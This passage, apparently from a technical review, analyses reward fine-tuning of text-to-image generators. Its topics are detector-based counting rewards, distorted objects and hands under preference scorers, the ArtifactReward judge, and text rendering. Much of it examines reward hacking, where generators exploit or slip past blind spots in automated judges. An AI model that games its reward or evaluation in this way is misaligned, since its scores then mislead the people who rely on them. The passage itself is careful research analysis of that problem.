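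Sabour and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to word the question in more detail and rule out specific cheats. This worked when there were few loopholes but became brittle with four or more conditions. The second was to split the question into several simpler ones and add up the scores, which they found more robust. For the clock, they asked whether the hour hand was between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand was at 9 and whether the second hand was at 12.

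An image can still have writing on the clock face, but the writing no longer counts as an answer to any of the three questions. The first question is still too loose, because an image can pass with the hour hand anywhere between 4 and 5, when at 4:45 it should be three quarters of the way to 5.

It is less clear how to do the same for turtles. A judge can check the position of each clock hand without being able to tell the time, but it would have to count the turtles to answer almost any set of questions that establishes whether there are six.

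### Preference scorers and small numbers

Judges of this general type have at least some ability to detect counts. In another experiment, Sabour and colleagues used a combination of PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIPScore as the reward, with no object detector, and measured the results on GenEval, which uses one.

The search raised counting accuracy from 63% to 90%. Generating several pictures and keeping the highest-scoring one reached 82%. I find the second figure more informative, because selection only chooses among pictures the generator would have drawn anyway, so the combined score must have tended to favor those with the right count. This is good evidence that these scorers, at least together, are sensitive to the difference between, say, three objects and four. It doesn't show that the sensitivity would survive a long training run, in which the generator has much more opportunity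 to find a shortcut.

### Training with a detector

Liu and colleagues built the count directly into the reward, using the detector formula described earlier. For "six turtles", a picture with eight turtles would lose a third of the reward. Writing "six" above the turtles wouldn't raise the reward, because the detector shouldn't count the word as a turtle.

Counting made up 5 of every 17 training prompts, with the rest covering positions, colors and combinations of objects. These are the counting results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, all according to object detectors:

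| Counting test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard GenEval prompts | 50% | 95% |
| 20 kinds of object left out of training | 53% | 86% |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |

The first result is a large improvement and puts the model ahead of GPT-4o, which scored 85% on the same test. The second shows that most of the gain carries over to unfamiliar objects. In the third, accuracy more than tripled on numbers the generator had never trained on, so it learned something more general than how to draw groups of two, three and four. But it still got more than half of these pictures wrong, so someone who knew only the 95% figure would badly overestimate how well it draws six turtles.

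The reward formula penalizes the same mistake less when the requested number is larger. One extra object lowers the reward by 0.5 when the prompt asks for two, but by only 0.17 when it asks for six. This probably matters less than it seems, because dividing by the spread of rewards within each group scales the smaller penalty back up when the pictures differ only in their counts. I suspect the bigger obstacles at larger numbers are that the starting generator rarely draws the right count and that crowded pictures are harder for the detector.

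### Would a person count the same number?

GenEval's detection pipeline supplied both the training reward and the main test score, so training could teach the generator anything that makes the detector output the right number. Some of these changes are harmless, such as spacing giraffes farther apart, which also makes them easier for people to count. But the detector may also count a half-formed giraffe or miss an extra one in the background, and in either case a person would get a different number.

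Detector accuracy can also hold steady while the pictures get worse, as it did when Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty. On a separate set of prompts, the model's ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to 0.44 without the penalty and rose to 1.03 with it.

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained model on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark whose objects and relationships differ substantially from those in the training prompts. The model's numeracy score rose from 0.593 to 0.675, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from fitting GenEval. The gain looks much smaller than the one on GenEval, but the two scales may not be comparable.

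The two benchmarks rank even untrained generators differently. Janus-Pro-7B beats the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval counting, 59% to 50%, but loses on T2I-CompBench++ numeracy, 0.441 to 0.593. The difference might come from the prompts or the scoring methods. Either way, a single automatic counting score is weak evidence of how well a generator counts.

Later research can inherit the same limits. *Flow-OPD* (2026) trains a generator from several specialized models, including the GenEval-trained model from Liu and colleagues, and reuses their training and test prompts. Better results on those prompts would be weak evidence of how well the generator handles larger numbers, and it could learn errors from Liu and colleagues' model that the detector never penalized.

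An audit could address both problems by having people count the objects in a sample of pictures without knowing how many the prompt requested. The sample should include pictures from before and after training, with prompts for five or more objects, where the detector's own figures are already much worse. The audit would need repeating for newer generators, since the detector's agreement with people can change as the pictures do.

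## Distorted objects under four different rewards

A detector can count six giraffes in a picture even if one has five legs. In January 2026, Hong and colleagues published a study of such distortions. They trained one generator on four rewards and found malformed objects under all four. They also tested whether common scorers rank an undistorted picture above a distorted one, and they built an extra reward to penalize the distortions.

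### The generator and its rewards

The generator was Janus-Pro, in versions with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (1B and 7B). It builds a picture patch by patch, choosing each patch at random with probabilities that depend on the earlier ones, much as a language model picks its next word. Group-relative training therefore works on it without the extra noise that flow-matching models need. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of these rewards:

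- HPS (human preference score), one of the preference scorers built on CLIP.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches a picture for objects by name.
- ORM (outcome reward model), a multimodal language model. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*, developed it by fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision 7B on 288,000 examples to answer yes or no to whether an image accurately represents its prompt.
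- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

The training prompts came from earlier research on the same generator. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, also designed a detector reward for it. If the prompt describes a spatial relationship, that reward is

0.6 × (position score) + 0.4 × (share of the named objects that the detector finds).

The position score is 1 if the objects are far enough apart in the right direction and 0 if the direction is wrong. For "a photo of a cup above a tennis racket", a picture earns 1 if the detector finds both objects with the cup on top, and 0.4 if it finds them the other way round. For prompts that specify a number, only an exact count earns credit, so a picture with nine loaves instead of four scores the same as one with five.

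A reward with so few possible values produces many ties. The detector scores that Hong and colleagues print for individual pictures (0.4, 0.9 and 1.0) are consistent with such a rule.

### Different styles, similar distortions

HPS training led to vibrant colors, dramatic lighting and rich backgrounds, often to the point of oversaturation. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler scenes that centered on the named objects, looked flatter and varied less. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS did not remove the oversaturation.

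Structural artifacts appeared under every reward. Some pictures had distorted shapes, such as a physically impossible tennis racket. Others had duplicated or broken parts, such as extra limbs or heads. In a third group, separate things merged, as in one picture of a human body with a bear's head.

Crowded backgrounds do not seem to be the only source of artifacts, because the simple pictures from the detector and ORM runs were not mostly free of them. Without defect counts, it is unclear whether the busier HPS pictures had more.

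The main picture comparison covers three prompts and shows trained generators with and without the extra reward. It includes no pictures from the untrained Janus-Pro, so it shows that distortions were present after training but not that training caused them. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a similar picture from a generator optimized for HPSv3, a newer preference scorer. The picture does well on superficial visual quality but fails on structure and details of the prompt. This is only one picture, but it suggests that the problem isn't specific to the older HPS.

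### The test on 202 pairs

To test whether the scorers could detect such flaws, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair shared a prompt, but people had judged one free of artifacts and the other flawed. A scorer received 1 for scoring the clean picture higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring the flawed one higher. The last column below, calculated from their counts, excludes ties.

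| Scorer | Clean higher | Tie | Flawed higher | Accuracy | Correct when not tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 78% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 74% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 78% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 68% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 51% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 42% |
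| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 | 40% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 | 81% |

UnifiedReward is another multimodal judge, MANIQA measures image quality as DeQA does, and ArtifactReward is the scorer that Hong and colleagues built.

HPS and ORM have almost the same accuracy but behave very differently. HPS always rates one image above the other, but its 108 correct choices and 94 wrong ones are consistent with chance. ORM usually rates the two images equally, but when its ratings differ, it is right about three times in four. The same is true of Grounding DINO, perhaps because some objects are so mangled that the detector no longer recognizes them. ORM and Grounding DINO therefore detect a few artifacts, probably the worst, and miss the rest, so the claim that they can't detect artifacts is slightly too strong.

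MANIQA scores the flawed picture higher too often for chance to explain, and the aesthetic predictor tends to do the same. But the pairs can't show that the flaws themselves raise either score, because the two pictures may also differ in lighting, composition or color. Painting out the flaw and scoring the same picture again, as in the shop-sign example, would test this. The pairs are still realistic for predicting what training will do, because a training group also consists of different pictures for the same prompt.

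DeQA ranks distorted pictures no better than chance, which weakens the earlier evidence that quality held up in the Flow-GRPO runs. DeQA scores stayed near their starting value in those runs when training included a KL penalty, but this can't establish that distorted objects stayed equally rare. DeQA may still be a good guide to blur, noise and similar problems.

Hong and colleagues print four of the pairs as representative, and HPS prefers the flawed picture in all four. HPS preferred the clean picture in slightly more than half of the full set, so four pairs picked at random would all show the opposite preference only about one time in twenty. The examples therefore make HPS look worse than it is.

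### What ties and wrong preferences do to training

If each pair were its own training group, a tie would have no effect. Otherwise, the higher-scoring picture would get an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference in scores.

Over the 202 pairs, HPS would push toward the clean picture in 108 and toward the flawed one in 94. ORM would push toward the clean picture in 39 and toward the flawed one in 14, and would have no effect in the other 149. The net push toward clean pictures is 14 pairs for HPS and 25 for ORM. Giving ties half credit is sensible because accuracy then measures this net push on a different scale, with 0.5 meaning no net push.

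The net figure does not show the 94 cases in which HPS would reinforce a flawed picture. Opposite pushes cancel only to the extent that the generator learns something general from them, such as how to draw rackets. If it learns separately for each prompt, rackets may improve for some prompts and get worse for others. HPS also gives the same picture the same score every time, so its mistakes are erratic but repeatable. Such mistakes can increase a defect even when flawed and clean pictures have equal average scores.

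A tie between a flawed picture and a sound one is easier to fix than a wrong ranking. If ORM gives both the same score, adding a second reward that penalizes the flaw will rank them correctly, however small its weight. But if HPS scores the flawed picture higher, the second reward needs enough weight to overcome the difference.

However, a bad second reward can just as easily break a tie in favor of the flawed picture. In one of the printed pairs, for the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", Grounding DINO gives both pictures 1.0, while HPS gives the clean one 0.2795 and the flawed one 0.2988. If training adds the two rewards, the flawed picture scores about 0.02 higher, entirely because of HPS.

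Grounding DINO scores tied on 143 of the 202 pairs, so HPS might often determine the ranking when the two are combined. This may be why the combined run kept the HPS look even though detector scores vary over a much wider range. Hong and colleagues observed that this run remained biased toward gains in HPS.

The same reasoning applies to a larger mix of rewards. Jiang and colleagues average the scores of several vision models, partly to stop the generator from exploiting any one of them. Averaging helps if the models have different weaknesses, but the average won't respond to a bent racket if none of the models does.

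### How ArtifactReward works

Hong and colleagues built their extra reward from an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without changing its weights. They changed only the question it answers, using about 200 labelled images and a procedure called automatic prompt optimization:

1. The first version of the question is "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" The model answers it for the labelled images.
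2. The program collects the mistakes, meaning clean images for which "yes" is more probable than "no" and flawed images for which it is less probable.
3. For several samples of these mistakes, the program generates a criticism of the question and then a revised question that takes the criticism into account.
4. It scores the old and new questions on the labelled images and keeps the best few.
5. After several rounds, it returns the question with the highest score.

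The score in step 4 is the log-likelihood of the correct labels. With natural logarithms, a flawed image adds −0.11 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and −2.30 if it gives 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore lower the score the most, so the score favors questions that separate the two kinds of image without producing confident wrong answers.

The optimized question covers anomalies such as irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. The reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". For a prompt for a handbag to the left of a toaster, the clean picture scored 0.79 and the flawed one 0.44. ORM gave the clean picture 0.60 and the flawed one 1.0.

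The question doesn't include the prompt that produced the picture, so the model has to guess from the image whether a two-headed dragon is a mistake or was requested. The advantage of asking only about artifacts is that a good match to the prompt can't offset a distorted hand in the score. The reward that ArtifactReward supplements has to enforce faithfulness to the prompt.

Its accuracy of 0.80 may be a little too high. In describing the optimization and the test, Hong and colleagues don't say whether any of the labelled images also appear in the 202 pairs. If they do, the test partly measures how well the question fits the images used to optimize it.

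This problem is probably small, because the procedure adjusts a short question rather than billions of weights. If it chose the best of 50 equally good questions by their accuracy on 200 images, luck alone would add about six points to the winner's accuracy, or less if the questions tended to make the same mistakes. Subtracting six points would leave an accuracy of 0.74, still above ImageReward's 0.68. Even without any overlap, though, the score might be lower on artifacts from other generators. ArtifactReward also preferred the flawed picture in 39 of the pairs.

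### Results with and without it

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of their four training setups and to the mix of rewards from T2I-R1. They then tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some general knowledge, such as a description of a red bridge over a bay in San Francisco. GPT-4o grades the pictures for realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt. These are the results for the 7B model:

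| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 0.547 | | 0.553 | |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 mix | 0.593 | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.600 |

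Realism rose in every setup, and the five final scores are close together even though the starting scores were not. HPS gained the most realism, but every setup that included HPS lost much of its gain in aesthetics.

The two rewards' different scales may explain part of this pattern. In each of the four printed pairs, the HPS scores differ by at most 0.06, while the ArtifactReward scores differ by at least 0.35. If training simply adds the two scores, ArtifactReward will usually outweigh HPS, and the large gain over HPS alone would come partly from replacing HPS as the main reward rather than supplementing it.

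The gains also appear on EvalAlign, another benchmark graded by a multimodal model. Its faithfulness score measures how closely a picture matches reality, so it is more relevant to distorted objects than a general realism score.

| EvalAlign faithfulness | 1B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.764 | 0.869 |
| HPS | 0.757 | 0.854 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.783 | 0.896 |
| ORM | 0.756 | 0.861 |
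| T2I-R1 mix | 0.769 | 0.906 |
| HPS with ArtifactReward | 0.930 | 1.068 |
| Grounding DINO with ArtifactReward | 0.895 | 0.984 |
| ORM with ArtifactReward | 0.914 | 0.925 |
| T2I-R1 mix with ArtifactReward | 0.902 | 0.964 |

This table omits the combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. At 7B, Hong and colleagues report identical scores for the combination and for Grounding DINO alone, both with and without ArtifactReward, probably because of a copying error.

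### Did the artifacts persist?

The evidence that the distortions persist is fairly good. Hong and colleagues tracked the average ArtifactReward score during training on the original rewards and found no meaningful improvement under any of them, at either model size. Similarly, the original rewards changed EvalAlign faithfulness by less than 5%, while the runs with ArtifactReward ended well above the untrained generator.

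The second comparison is more important because it is the closest thing here to an experiment on the cause. A flat score alone might mean that Janus-Pro had reached the limit of what it could draw. But faithfulness rose once the reward penalized artifacts, which shows that the generator could improve on this measure and makes the missing penalty a better explanation for why the artifacts had stayed.

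But the measurements all depend on models. ArtifactReward scores artifacts, GPT-4o grades realism, and another multimodal model grades faithfulness. Judging ArtifactReward by its own rising score would be circular, so the other two graders provide a partly independent check. They could still share some of its weaknesses, so training might have replaced visible artifacts with ones that all three models fail to detect. People labelled the 202 pairs, but Hong and colleagues don't report human-judged defect rates for the generators' pictures before and after training.

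An imperfect detector also makes real changes look smaller. Suppose it flags 80% of flawed pictures and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. If the true defect rate rose from 30% to 40%, the share of flagged pictures would rise only from 38% to 44%. The defect rate may therefore have risen moderately even when the curve looks flat.

### Did they become more common?

Realism, as scored by GPT-4o, rose under every reward for the 1B model, even without ArtifactReward. For the 7B model, it fell from 0.547 to 0.475 under HPS and to 0.517 under Grounding DINO, but rose under ORM and under the combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. The table gives no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller fall is noise.

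WISE's overall score hides the fall under Grounding DINO, because it gives 70% of the weight to consistency with the prompt and only 20% to realism. The overall score was 0.4685 before training and 0.4689 after.

Realism can also fall for reasons other than distorted objects. HPS training oversaturated the colors, which would make pictures look less real even if every racket were undistorted. EvalAlign supports this reading. Under HPS, the 7B model lost 13% of its realism score but less than 2% of its faithfulness score. Under Grounding DINO, realism fell by 5% while faithfulness rose by 3%.

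A third benchmark, LMM4LMM, also gives little sign of a large decline. Its perception score, which covers clarity, authenticity and aesthetics, fell from 0.439 to 0.436 at 7B under HPS and rose under the other rewards. Together, these results make it likely that HPS reduced the realism of the larger model's images, but they are weak evidence that any of the rewards made distorted objects more common.

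### Causes other than the reward

Distortions can also come from the training method. *MAR-GRPO* (2026) studied generators that combine patch-by-patch generation with a diffusion model, which turns noise into image detail. Ordinary group-relative training improved accuracy somewhat but produced distorted spatial layouts and less coherent rooms. The improvements came from changing the training method rather than the reward. Keeping the diffusion part fixed made training more stable, and adding further changes made the pictures more structurally consistent than those of the untrained generator.

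*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports another pattern that suggests the training method is at fault. Flow-GRPO improved slowly for about 500 epochs, then characteristic artifacts appeared in images for almost every prompt. The artifacts were specific to certain epochs and could change quickly. A defect that a fixed judge rewards should tend to build up over time, so these short-lived artifacts look more like training instability.

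*PortraitGen* (2026) suggests a different obstacle, that group-relative training gives the generator no images of photographic quality to learn from. If every picture in a group has a bad hand, even a perfect judge can only favor the least bad one. This can't be the full explanation for Janus-Pro, whose scores improved with ArtifactReward even though its groups contained no photographs. The generator must already have been producing some pictures with fewer flaws.

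Unstable training is harder to rule out as a cause. The runs with and without ArtifactReward differed in their reward, so the reward matters, but it may not be the original source of the distortions. A penalty on artifacts could also suppress damage caused by unstable training. Counting defects in the untrained generator's pictures would help to separate the two explanations, because unstable training can't have caused flaws that were already there.

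### Whether "reward hacking" is the right term

Hong and colleagues call the distortions reward hacking, which they describe as images getting high scores despite poor visual quality. That description covers both active exploitation and passive tolerance, as when Grounding DINO still gives a score of 1.0 to a bent racket that the untrained generator already drew.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as scores going up while people judge the images to be worse. A distortion that merely persists doesn't meet that definition. The 7B model trained on HPS might meet it, since its realism fell, but GPT-4o did the grading rather than people.

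Hong and colleagues describe both a shared blind spot and a loophole that the generator can exploit. For the structural artifacts, "blind spot" fits the evidence better. Exploitation would require evidence that distorted pictures score higher because of the distortion. The many ties suggest tolerance of the distortion, and the wrong preferences could come from other differences between the pictures. The oversaturated colors under HPS are a better candidate for exploitation, because HPS appears to favor strong color directly.

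The choice of term matters because the two problems need different remedies. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses two types of reward against known failures. A pointwise reward checks a single image for a flaw, as ArtifactReward does. A reference-based reward compares the image with one that the frozen starting model made for the same prompt, which suits failures where the trained model drifts away from the starting model. This comparison could catch the oversaturation under HPS, but it might well miss a bent racket if the starting model had drawn one too.

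## Malformed hands and bodies

Image generators have more trouble with bodies than with objects. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 reviewers checked 600 images from Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. Most reviewers found no defect in 136 of the images of objects and scenes, but in only 18 of the images of people and hands. If each group made up half of the set, the defect-free shares would be 45% and 6%. Part of the gap may exist because people inspect a hand more closely than a chair leg, though flaws that people notice easily also bother them.

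The study compares three finished generators, so it doesn't show whether reward fine-tuning made hands better or worse. The tuning experiments below report only sample pictures, ratings of overall quality and automatic scores, not human counts of defects before and after tuning.

### An improvement under a general preference score

In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) tuned a generator on HPSv2 and report that structural artifacts became less common. This is surprising, because HPS did little better than chance when Hong and colleagues tested it on distorted pictures. The result doesn't fit a simple explanation in which defects multiply if the judge doesn't penalize them.

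Unlike group-relative training, Chen and colleagues' method relies on HPSv2 being a neural network. A program can therefore calculate how each small change to a picture would change the picture's score, then trace that effect back through the generation steps to the generator's weights. They traced it through half of the 50 steps and trained on the 2,000 lowest-scoring prompts for 4,800 updates of 64 pictures each, or about 150 pictures per prompt. HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor images, so they stopped training early to limit the damage.

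The paper gives no count of artifacts to support its claim about them. Its table of training stages contains only automatic scores, such as GenEval, which rose from 79.0 to 82.9 during reward fine-tuning, and PickScore, which rose from 21.5 to 22.1. Hands appear only in sample pictures from the finished model, including one of a chef slicing a tomato and one of a craftsman carving wood. The paper includes no matching pictures from before the fine-tuning.

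It is also unclear whether artifacts became rarer than before reward fine-tuning or only rarer than in a run that went on too long. The first seems more likely, because the same sentence also attributes better text alignment to the method, and alignment scores did rise from the previous stage. But that previous stage may partly explain the improvement in bodies, because it trained the generator on 1,033 hand-picked images, chosen with special attention to people and animals.

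### Does preference track anatomy?

A general preference score could improve bodies even if it has no specific ability to check them. HPSv2 was trained on human choices between pictures, and people tend to choose the picture with the sounder body. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson asked more than 40 raters to compare pairs of images on six qualities and overall. The overall ratings correlated strongly with the anatomy ratings, and HPSv2's scores had a correlation of 0.398 with the overall ratings.

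Even if anatomical quality and the score both correlate positively with overall preference, they may not correlate positively with each other. Suppose their correlations with overall preference are 0.6 for anatomy and 0.4 for the score. If the score is related to anatomy only through overall preference, the correlation between them is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from −0.49 to 0.97, so the score could even tend to be higher for worse bodies.

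*ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to measuring the third correlation, but for PickScore rather than HPSv2. It uses RichHF-18K, a dataset of generated images with human plausibility ratings. PickScore's correlation with those ratings was 0.010. A small image network trained directly on such ratings reached 0.495 from the image alone, so the images contain plenty of usable information about plausibility that PickScore barely reflects.

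This comparison may slightly underrate PickScore. PickScore was trained to choose between pictures for the same prompt, but the test pools different prompts, so differences between subjects could hide some of its sensitivity to flaws. Plausibility also covers more than anatomy. Still, together with the near-chance result for HPS, the comparison suggests that training on a preference scorer of this type would improve bodies only weakly.

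A weak relationship could also reverse as training continues, which would explain the need for early stopping. In a hypothetical generator, 40% of pictures get low scores, and 40% of those contain a malformed body. Nearly all the rest get ordinary scores, and 15% of those contain one. One picture in a thousand gets a very high score, and 60% of those contain one. If each round of training multiplies the relative shares of the three groups by 1, 3 and 9, the overall rate of malformed bodies falls from 25% to 17% after two rounds, because low-scoring pictures become rare. It then climbs to 28% after five rounds and 40% after six, as very high-scoring pictures take over. The average score rises throughout, so, as with the turtles, it can't show when to stop. Chen and colleagues don't say how they decided when to stop.

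### People nobody asked for

Tuning can also make a generator add people to its images. In *E-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPS and CLIP together, and the tuned model occasionally drew human faces or humanoid shapes that the prompt didn't call for. Their examples include prompts for a jellyfish sleeping in a space station pod and for alien flowers and plants in front of mythical mountains. They don't report how often this happens.

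The automatic scores did not reveal the unwanted faces. With this pair of rewards, the average CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, rose from 0.388 to 0.401. ImageReward and PickScore, which were not part of the reward, also rose. If the unwanted faces are rare, they would hardly affect these averages.

Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to biases in the reward models, which would make it active exploitation. But the faces could also spread from prompts that call for them. The prompts in their comparison pictures include a papaya dressed as a sailor and a spoon with eyes and a smile, for which a humanlike face is correct. If many training prompts are like these, rewarding good faces could make faces more likely in general, because the generator uses the same weights for every prompt. A jellyfish could then acquire a face even if the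 judge never scored such a picture higher. The painting-out test would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues mention faces and humanoid shapes, not hands, so the link between unwanted people and more malformed hands is an inference. A face among flowers, for example, may appear without hands. But if the extra figures do have hands, and the generator draws hands no better than before, malformed hands will become more common. The busy-scene effect works the same way, but with added clutter instead of people.

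The size of the effect depends on the prompts. Suppose half of them ask for people, and 30% of pictures with people contain a malformed hand both before and after tuning. Suppose also that tuning raises the share of pictures with people from 2% to 10% on the other prompts. The rate of malformed hands on those prompts then rises from 0.6% to 3%, but the rate over all prompts rises only from 15.3% to 16.5%. An audit that used only prompts about people would show no increase.

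### A reward for having no artifacts

Researchers can train a judge to detect the defect and use it as the reward instead of a general preference score. Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this in *SynArtifact*, with models that are now old. They had people label 1,310 generated images for 13 kinds of artifact, such as distortion, omission and duplication, and 542 of the images had none. They then fine-tuned LLaVA to name the artifacts in a picture.

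The reward was high when LLaVA's answer resembled "No artifacts" and lower the more it resembled the names of the 13 kinds of artifact. Cao and colleagues used this reward to tune Stable Diffusion v1.5 on animal prompts, using Black and colleagues' training method.

In the sample pictures, distorted limbs improve, a bear loses its duplicated ears and a dog with an incomplete head gets a whole one. Eighteen volunteers rated picture quality from 1 to 7 and gave the tuned generator higher scores on average. But they rated the whole picture, so a sharper coat or a better background could also have raised the scores. Nobody counted limbs before and after, and the animal prompts provide little evidence about human hands.

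The judge itself was unreliable. For the version with the highest overall accuracy, the percentages that Cao and colleagues report imply these counts on their 265 test images:

| What people found | Images | LLaVA agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No artifacts | 112 | 102 |
| At least one artifact | 153 | 72 |
| Distortion in particular | 92 | 41 |

LLaVA classified 81 of the 153 flawed images as clean and missed the distortion in 51 of the 92 distorted images. Training on such a judge can still reduce distorted limbs, but the judge would miss most of those that remain, as in the street scenes. Some of the quick rise in reward during training could have come from this shift toward undetected flaws.

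### Locating the flaw before scoring it

ImageDoctor is a more recent judge, built on the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Guo and colleagues trained it on 16,000 images from RichHF-18K. It first draws boxes around areas that may be flawed, then writes an analysis of them, and finally scores the image for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. It also produces one heatmap of artifacts and another of mismatches with the prompt. Its plausibility scores correlate with the human ratings at 0.727.

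In the published version of the paper, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) show why separate scores are useful. The prompt was for a cat in a green bow tie, but the picture shows a cat with an extra tail and a tie of another color. ImageReward gives it 1.87, well above the average for any generator in their experiments, although those averages come from different prompts. ImageDoctor gives it 0.67 for matching the prompt and 0.75 for plausibility, and its written analysis mentions the tail.

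Guo and colleagues use the heatmaps to add a reward for each pixel. They then calculate a separate advantage for each position by comparing that position across the group, rather than applying one advantage to the whole picture.

For example, the picture of the six-fingered baker from the first section scored 7 in a group with scores of 9, 7, 7 and 1, which gave the whole picture an advantage of +0.33. If the heatmap takes 3 points off where the hand is, and nothing off the other three pictures at that position, the advantage there falls to −0.41. It stays at +0.33 in the rest of the picture, so the update discourages the hand while still encouraging the sign.

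Guo and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They report a 10% improvement over scalar rewards, which give a single number for the whole picture. That figure matches the rise in the average ImageReward score from 1.002 to 1.100 in this table.

| Training reward | Reward's correlation with human plausibility ratings | ImageReward after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | | 0.818 |
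| PickScore | 0.010 | 1.002 |
| RichHF | 0.693 | 0.879 |
| ImageDoctor, scores only | 0.727 | 1.029 |
| ImageDoctor, scores and heatmaps | 0.727 | 1.100 |

The 10% is a gain in ImageReward, one of three automatic scores reported for the tuned generators. It is not a human rating or a reduction in malformed bodies, although people's judgments were used to train and test ImageDoctor. The percentage means little because ImageReward has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every score would leave all the comparisons the same but shrink the gain to 5%. On the other two measures, the gains over PickScore were 2% and 3%.

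The RichHF row is the best reason to doubt that ImageReward can replace a count of flaws. RichHF, an earlier judge trained on the same human ratings, tracks plausibility far better than PickScore does. Yet the generator tuned on RichHF ended with a lower ImageReward score than the one tuned on PickScore. RichHF may have been harder to train on, but the result would also make sense if ImageReward mostly measures general appeal, with well-formed bodies as a small part of it.

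The evidence that the heatmaps remove local flaws is a set of sample pictures with the artifacts boxed. The pictures are consistent with what the heatmaps were designed to do, and adding the heatmaps did raise the score. But the pictures don't show how often a tuned generator still draws an extra tail.

### Once hands are covered

Rewards like ArtifactReward penalize visible flaws, so a generator can also score well by showing fewer hands. Suppose that 40 of 100 pictures show hands before tuning and 12 of those are malformed, while after tuning 20 show hands and 6 are malformed. The defect rate across all pictures halves, from 12% to 6%, but a person who asks for a picture with hands still gets a bad one 30% of the time.

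Comparing pictures position by position could make this worse. A plain wall has no artifact, so in the hand's position it receives at least as much reward as a well-drawn hand would, with less risk of a drawing error. No one has reported tuned generators hiding hands in this way, but none of these experiments would have detected it. SynArtifact's categories offer some protection because they include missing limbs and out-of-frame subjects, but they don't cover a hand in a pocket.

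Even a judge made specifically for hands would miss some defects. *HandEval* (2025) provides training data for such a judge, in pairs of good and bad hand images. The hands are either making gestures or holding objects, and the bad images cover six types of defect in roughly equal numbers, which is much more detailed than a single label for distortion. However, the bad images come from deliberately degrading hands, and a generator's flaws after thousands of updates may look different. A judge that examines one hand at a time would also accept two well-drawn left hands on the same person, or a perfect third hand on someone's shoulder.

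Some of the remaining defects would affect the whole image. In the study of 600 images, Imagen produced nearly 70 with no defect, more than Midjourney or FLUX. But participants labeled half of Imagen's images as having a global defect, and said its images tended to look unrealistic or computer-generated. Midjourney's images looked more realistic, but 72 of them had local defects. A reward that checked only hands and limbs would favor Imagen's kind of failure over Midjourney's. Training a realistic generator on that reward could make it draw hands with the right number of fingers but smooth, plastic-looking skin.

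## Misspelled signs and rewards that read only the text

Training an image generator on general preference scores can leave its spelling no better than before. A reward based only on the lettering improves the spelling, but the sign can then crowd out the rest of the picture.

### Spelling under preference rewards

Bu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGRPO*, tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev on the preference scorer HPSv3 and CLIP together. Neither scorer directly compares the lettering in a picture with the words the prompt asks for. The researchers used three versions of group-relative training, each with and without their own addition, AdaGRPO, which selects prompts of medium difficulty and compares each picture's score with a running average from earlier in training.

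They tested the results on UniGenBench, where the text score is the share of lettering requirements that the pictures meet. According to *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Gemini-2.5-Pro receives the picture, the prompt and a description of each requirement, and answers 1 or 0 with an explanation. A sign with one wrong letter therefore probably gets the same 0 as gibberish.

All the text scores below are multiples of 1/348, so the last column assumes 348 yes-or-no judgments per generator.

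| Training method | Overall score | Text score | Lettering judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untuned) | 59.86 | 33.62 | 117 |
| Flow-GRPO | 62.65 | 30.75 | 107 |
| Flow-GRPO with AdaGRPO | 63.24 | 30.46 | 106 |
| DanceGRPO | 61.15 | 30.46 | 106 |
| DanceGRPO with AdaGRPO | 62.41 | 29.89 | 104 |
| Flow-CPS | 62.65 | 27.30 | 95 |
| Flow-CPS with AdaGRPO | 63.31 | 30.75 | 107 |

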